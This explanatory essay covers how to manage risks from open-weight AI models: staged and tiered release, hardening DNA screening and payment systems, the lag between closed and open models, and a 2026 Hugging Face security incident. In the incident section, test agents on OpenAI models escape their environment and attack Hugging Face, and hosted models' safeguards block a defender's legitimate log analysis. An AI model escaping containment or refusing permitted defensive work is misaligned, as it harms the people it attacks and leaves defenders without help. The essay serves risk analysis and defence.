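| Resistance to changes | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that someone supplies |
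| Testing modified models | How to build common tests; which changes represent the worst case; which attacks and defenses are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the parts a developer withholds; how to make partly withheld models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing models | How to mark weights so that they stay identifiable, work out a model's ancestry and verify how someone trained it |

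Cybersecurity is an especially hard case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never learned how software fails would also be bad at repairing it.

### Staged and tiered release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Staged release lets a developer look for such faults while it can still correct them. The developer might first offer the model only through its own servers, then give it to selected testers, and publish the weights last.

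A developer can also put some of a model's layers on users' computers and keep the rest on its own servers. Users then can't run the model without the developer, much as a node in a peer-to-peer network can't run a model alone if other nodes hold some of the layers. But Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least for small models. Sending data back and forth for each token also slows the model down.

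In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose permanently basing access to each model on how dangerous it is. Most models would stay open. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, as with the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

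They acknowledge that verification and sandboxes would cost money to run, and that strict tiers could leave most of the world without the most capable models. Researchers at small or poor institutions would probably find it hardest to qualify. One dishonest or careless recipient could also leak the weights, and nobody could reverse that. A sandbox avoids this problem but gives researchers less freedom to modify the model.

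The proposal would also achieve little if a competitor published an equally capable model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people develop weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that risk, but the comparison shows why one company's restraint may not be enough. Özcan and colleagues want the national AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds, though they note the institutes have different priorities.

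If a dangerous model is already public, its developer can still try to make it obsolete by releasing a safer version, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests. This is easiest if the new version is also better at ordinary work, because most people then have their own reasons to switch.

### Strengthening what a misused model would attack

Patching a flaw in a server's software protects the server from attacks on that flaw, whichever model or person wrote them. This includes attacks written with open models, hosted models with weak filters and stolen weights. The money spent on patching isn't wasted if open models turn out to be less dangerous than people feared.

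The purchase of DNA is a useful checkpoint against biological weapons. Someone who gets instructions from a model still needs physical materials, and a company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening of such orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear plants. They also want AI safety institutes to tell the agencies responsible for these fields what new models can do.

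A bank can guard against fraud by delaying an unusual transfer and calling the customer on a number it already has. This works even if the criminal used a model to write a flawless message or imitate a relative's voice, because the bank checks the payment instead of the message.

Each of these defenses protects against only one kind of harm. A buyer can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, so screening works well only if nearly all suppliers do it. Delaying payments annoys honest customers. And some misuse passes through no checkpoint. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate on a home computer doesn't need to break into a server, order anything or move money.

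### Using the gap between closed and open models

New abilities often appear in closed models first. If defenders learn of a dangerous ability early, they have some time to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models have shrunk. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited a gap of 6 to 12 months. On December 3, Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 3 months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about 6 months behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, measured cybersecurity separately in October and found a gap of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight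 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores, so Epoch AI's is more relevant to patching software. Defenders with early access to a closed model have more time than either figure suggests. But they get no warning if an ability first appears in an open model, or if the developer of a closed model doesn't notice or disclose it.

A simple calculation shows what defenders could do in that time. Suppose that they need m days to find and repair the flaws a new model could exploit, and that owners then install the patches with an average delay of τ days. If open models catch up after G days, the share of machines with the patches by then is

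S = 1 − e^(−(G − m)/τ)

Ollama took about three weeks to repair Bleeding Llama, so the table uses 21 days for m. The two average delays are invented.

| Gap | Attentive owners (τ = 30 days) | Neglectful owners (τ = 365 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 17% |
| 6.5 months | Over 99% | 38% |

Three months would be enough for most organizations that patch promptly. Even six months would leave most neglected machines exposed, and Heartbleed still affected about 200,000 servers after almost three years, which suggests that such machines are common. Delays before the public warning matter too. Cyera privately reported Bleeding Llama three months before its CVE record was published, a delay as long as Raschka's whole gap.

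New screening systems for DNA or payments would take longer than a patch, because many companies have to agree on them or a legislature has to require them. The EU gave software makers until December 2027 to meet most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties. Defenders can use a gap of a few months to update a screening list or repair important programs, but only if the screening system and a way to distribute patches already exist.

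### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders may need an open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 attack on its systems. The company wanted AI to help work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

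The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them finish the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The passwords and other secrets in the log also never left the company, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had handled the request.

The intruder was a group of agents running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since reported that it was testing the agents' hacking ability with certain safeguards disabled, and that they escaped the test environment while trying to solve the tasks. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

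OpenAI could turn off the safeguards on its own models, but Hugging Face had no such control over other companies' models. When only the operator can change a model's refusals, they restrict every customer, including one defending itself against an attack, but not the operator. The same central control let Anthropic repair Fable 5 for everyone at once. That repair introduced a stricter classifier about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but it is unclear whether that classifier or another one stopped the analysis.

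An operator could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face instead recommends that, before an incident, companies choose and check a capable model they can run on their own machines. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face has an interest in this advice because its business depends on open models, but the advice follows from what happened.

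Smaller companies would find it harder to do the same. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) gives GLM 5.2's size as about 753 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up roughly 380 GB, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most small companies would have to rent machines.

Hugging Face needed a copy of the weights under its own control, but the weights didn't have to be public. A verified-access tier like the one Özcan and colleagues propose could have met that need if the company had qualified before the attack. But almost any company can become a target, and if a tier admitted all of them, the weights would probably leak.
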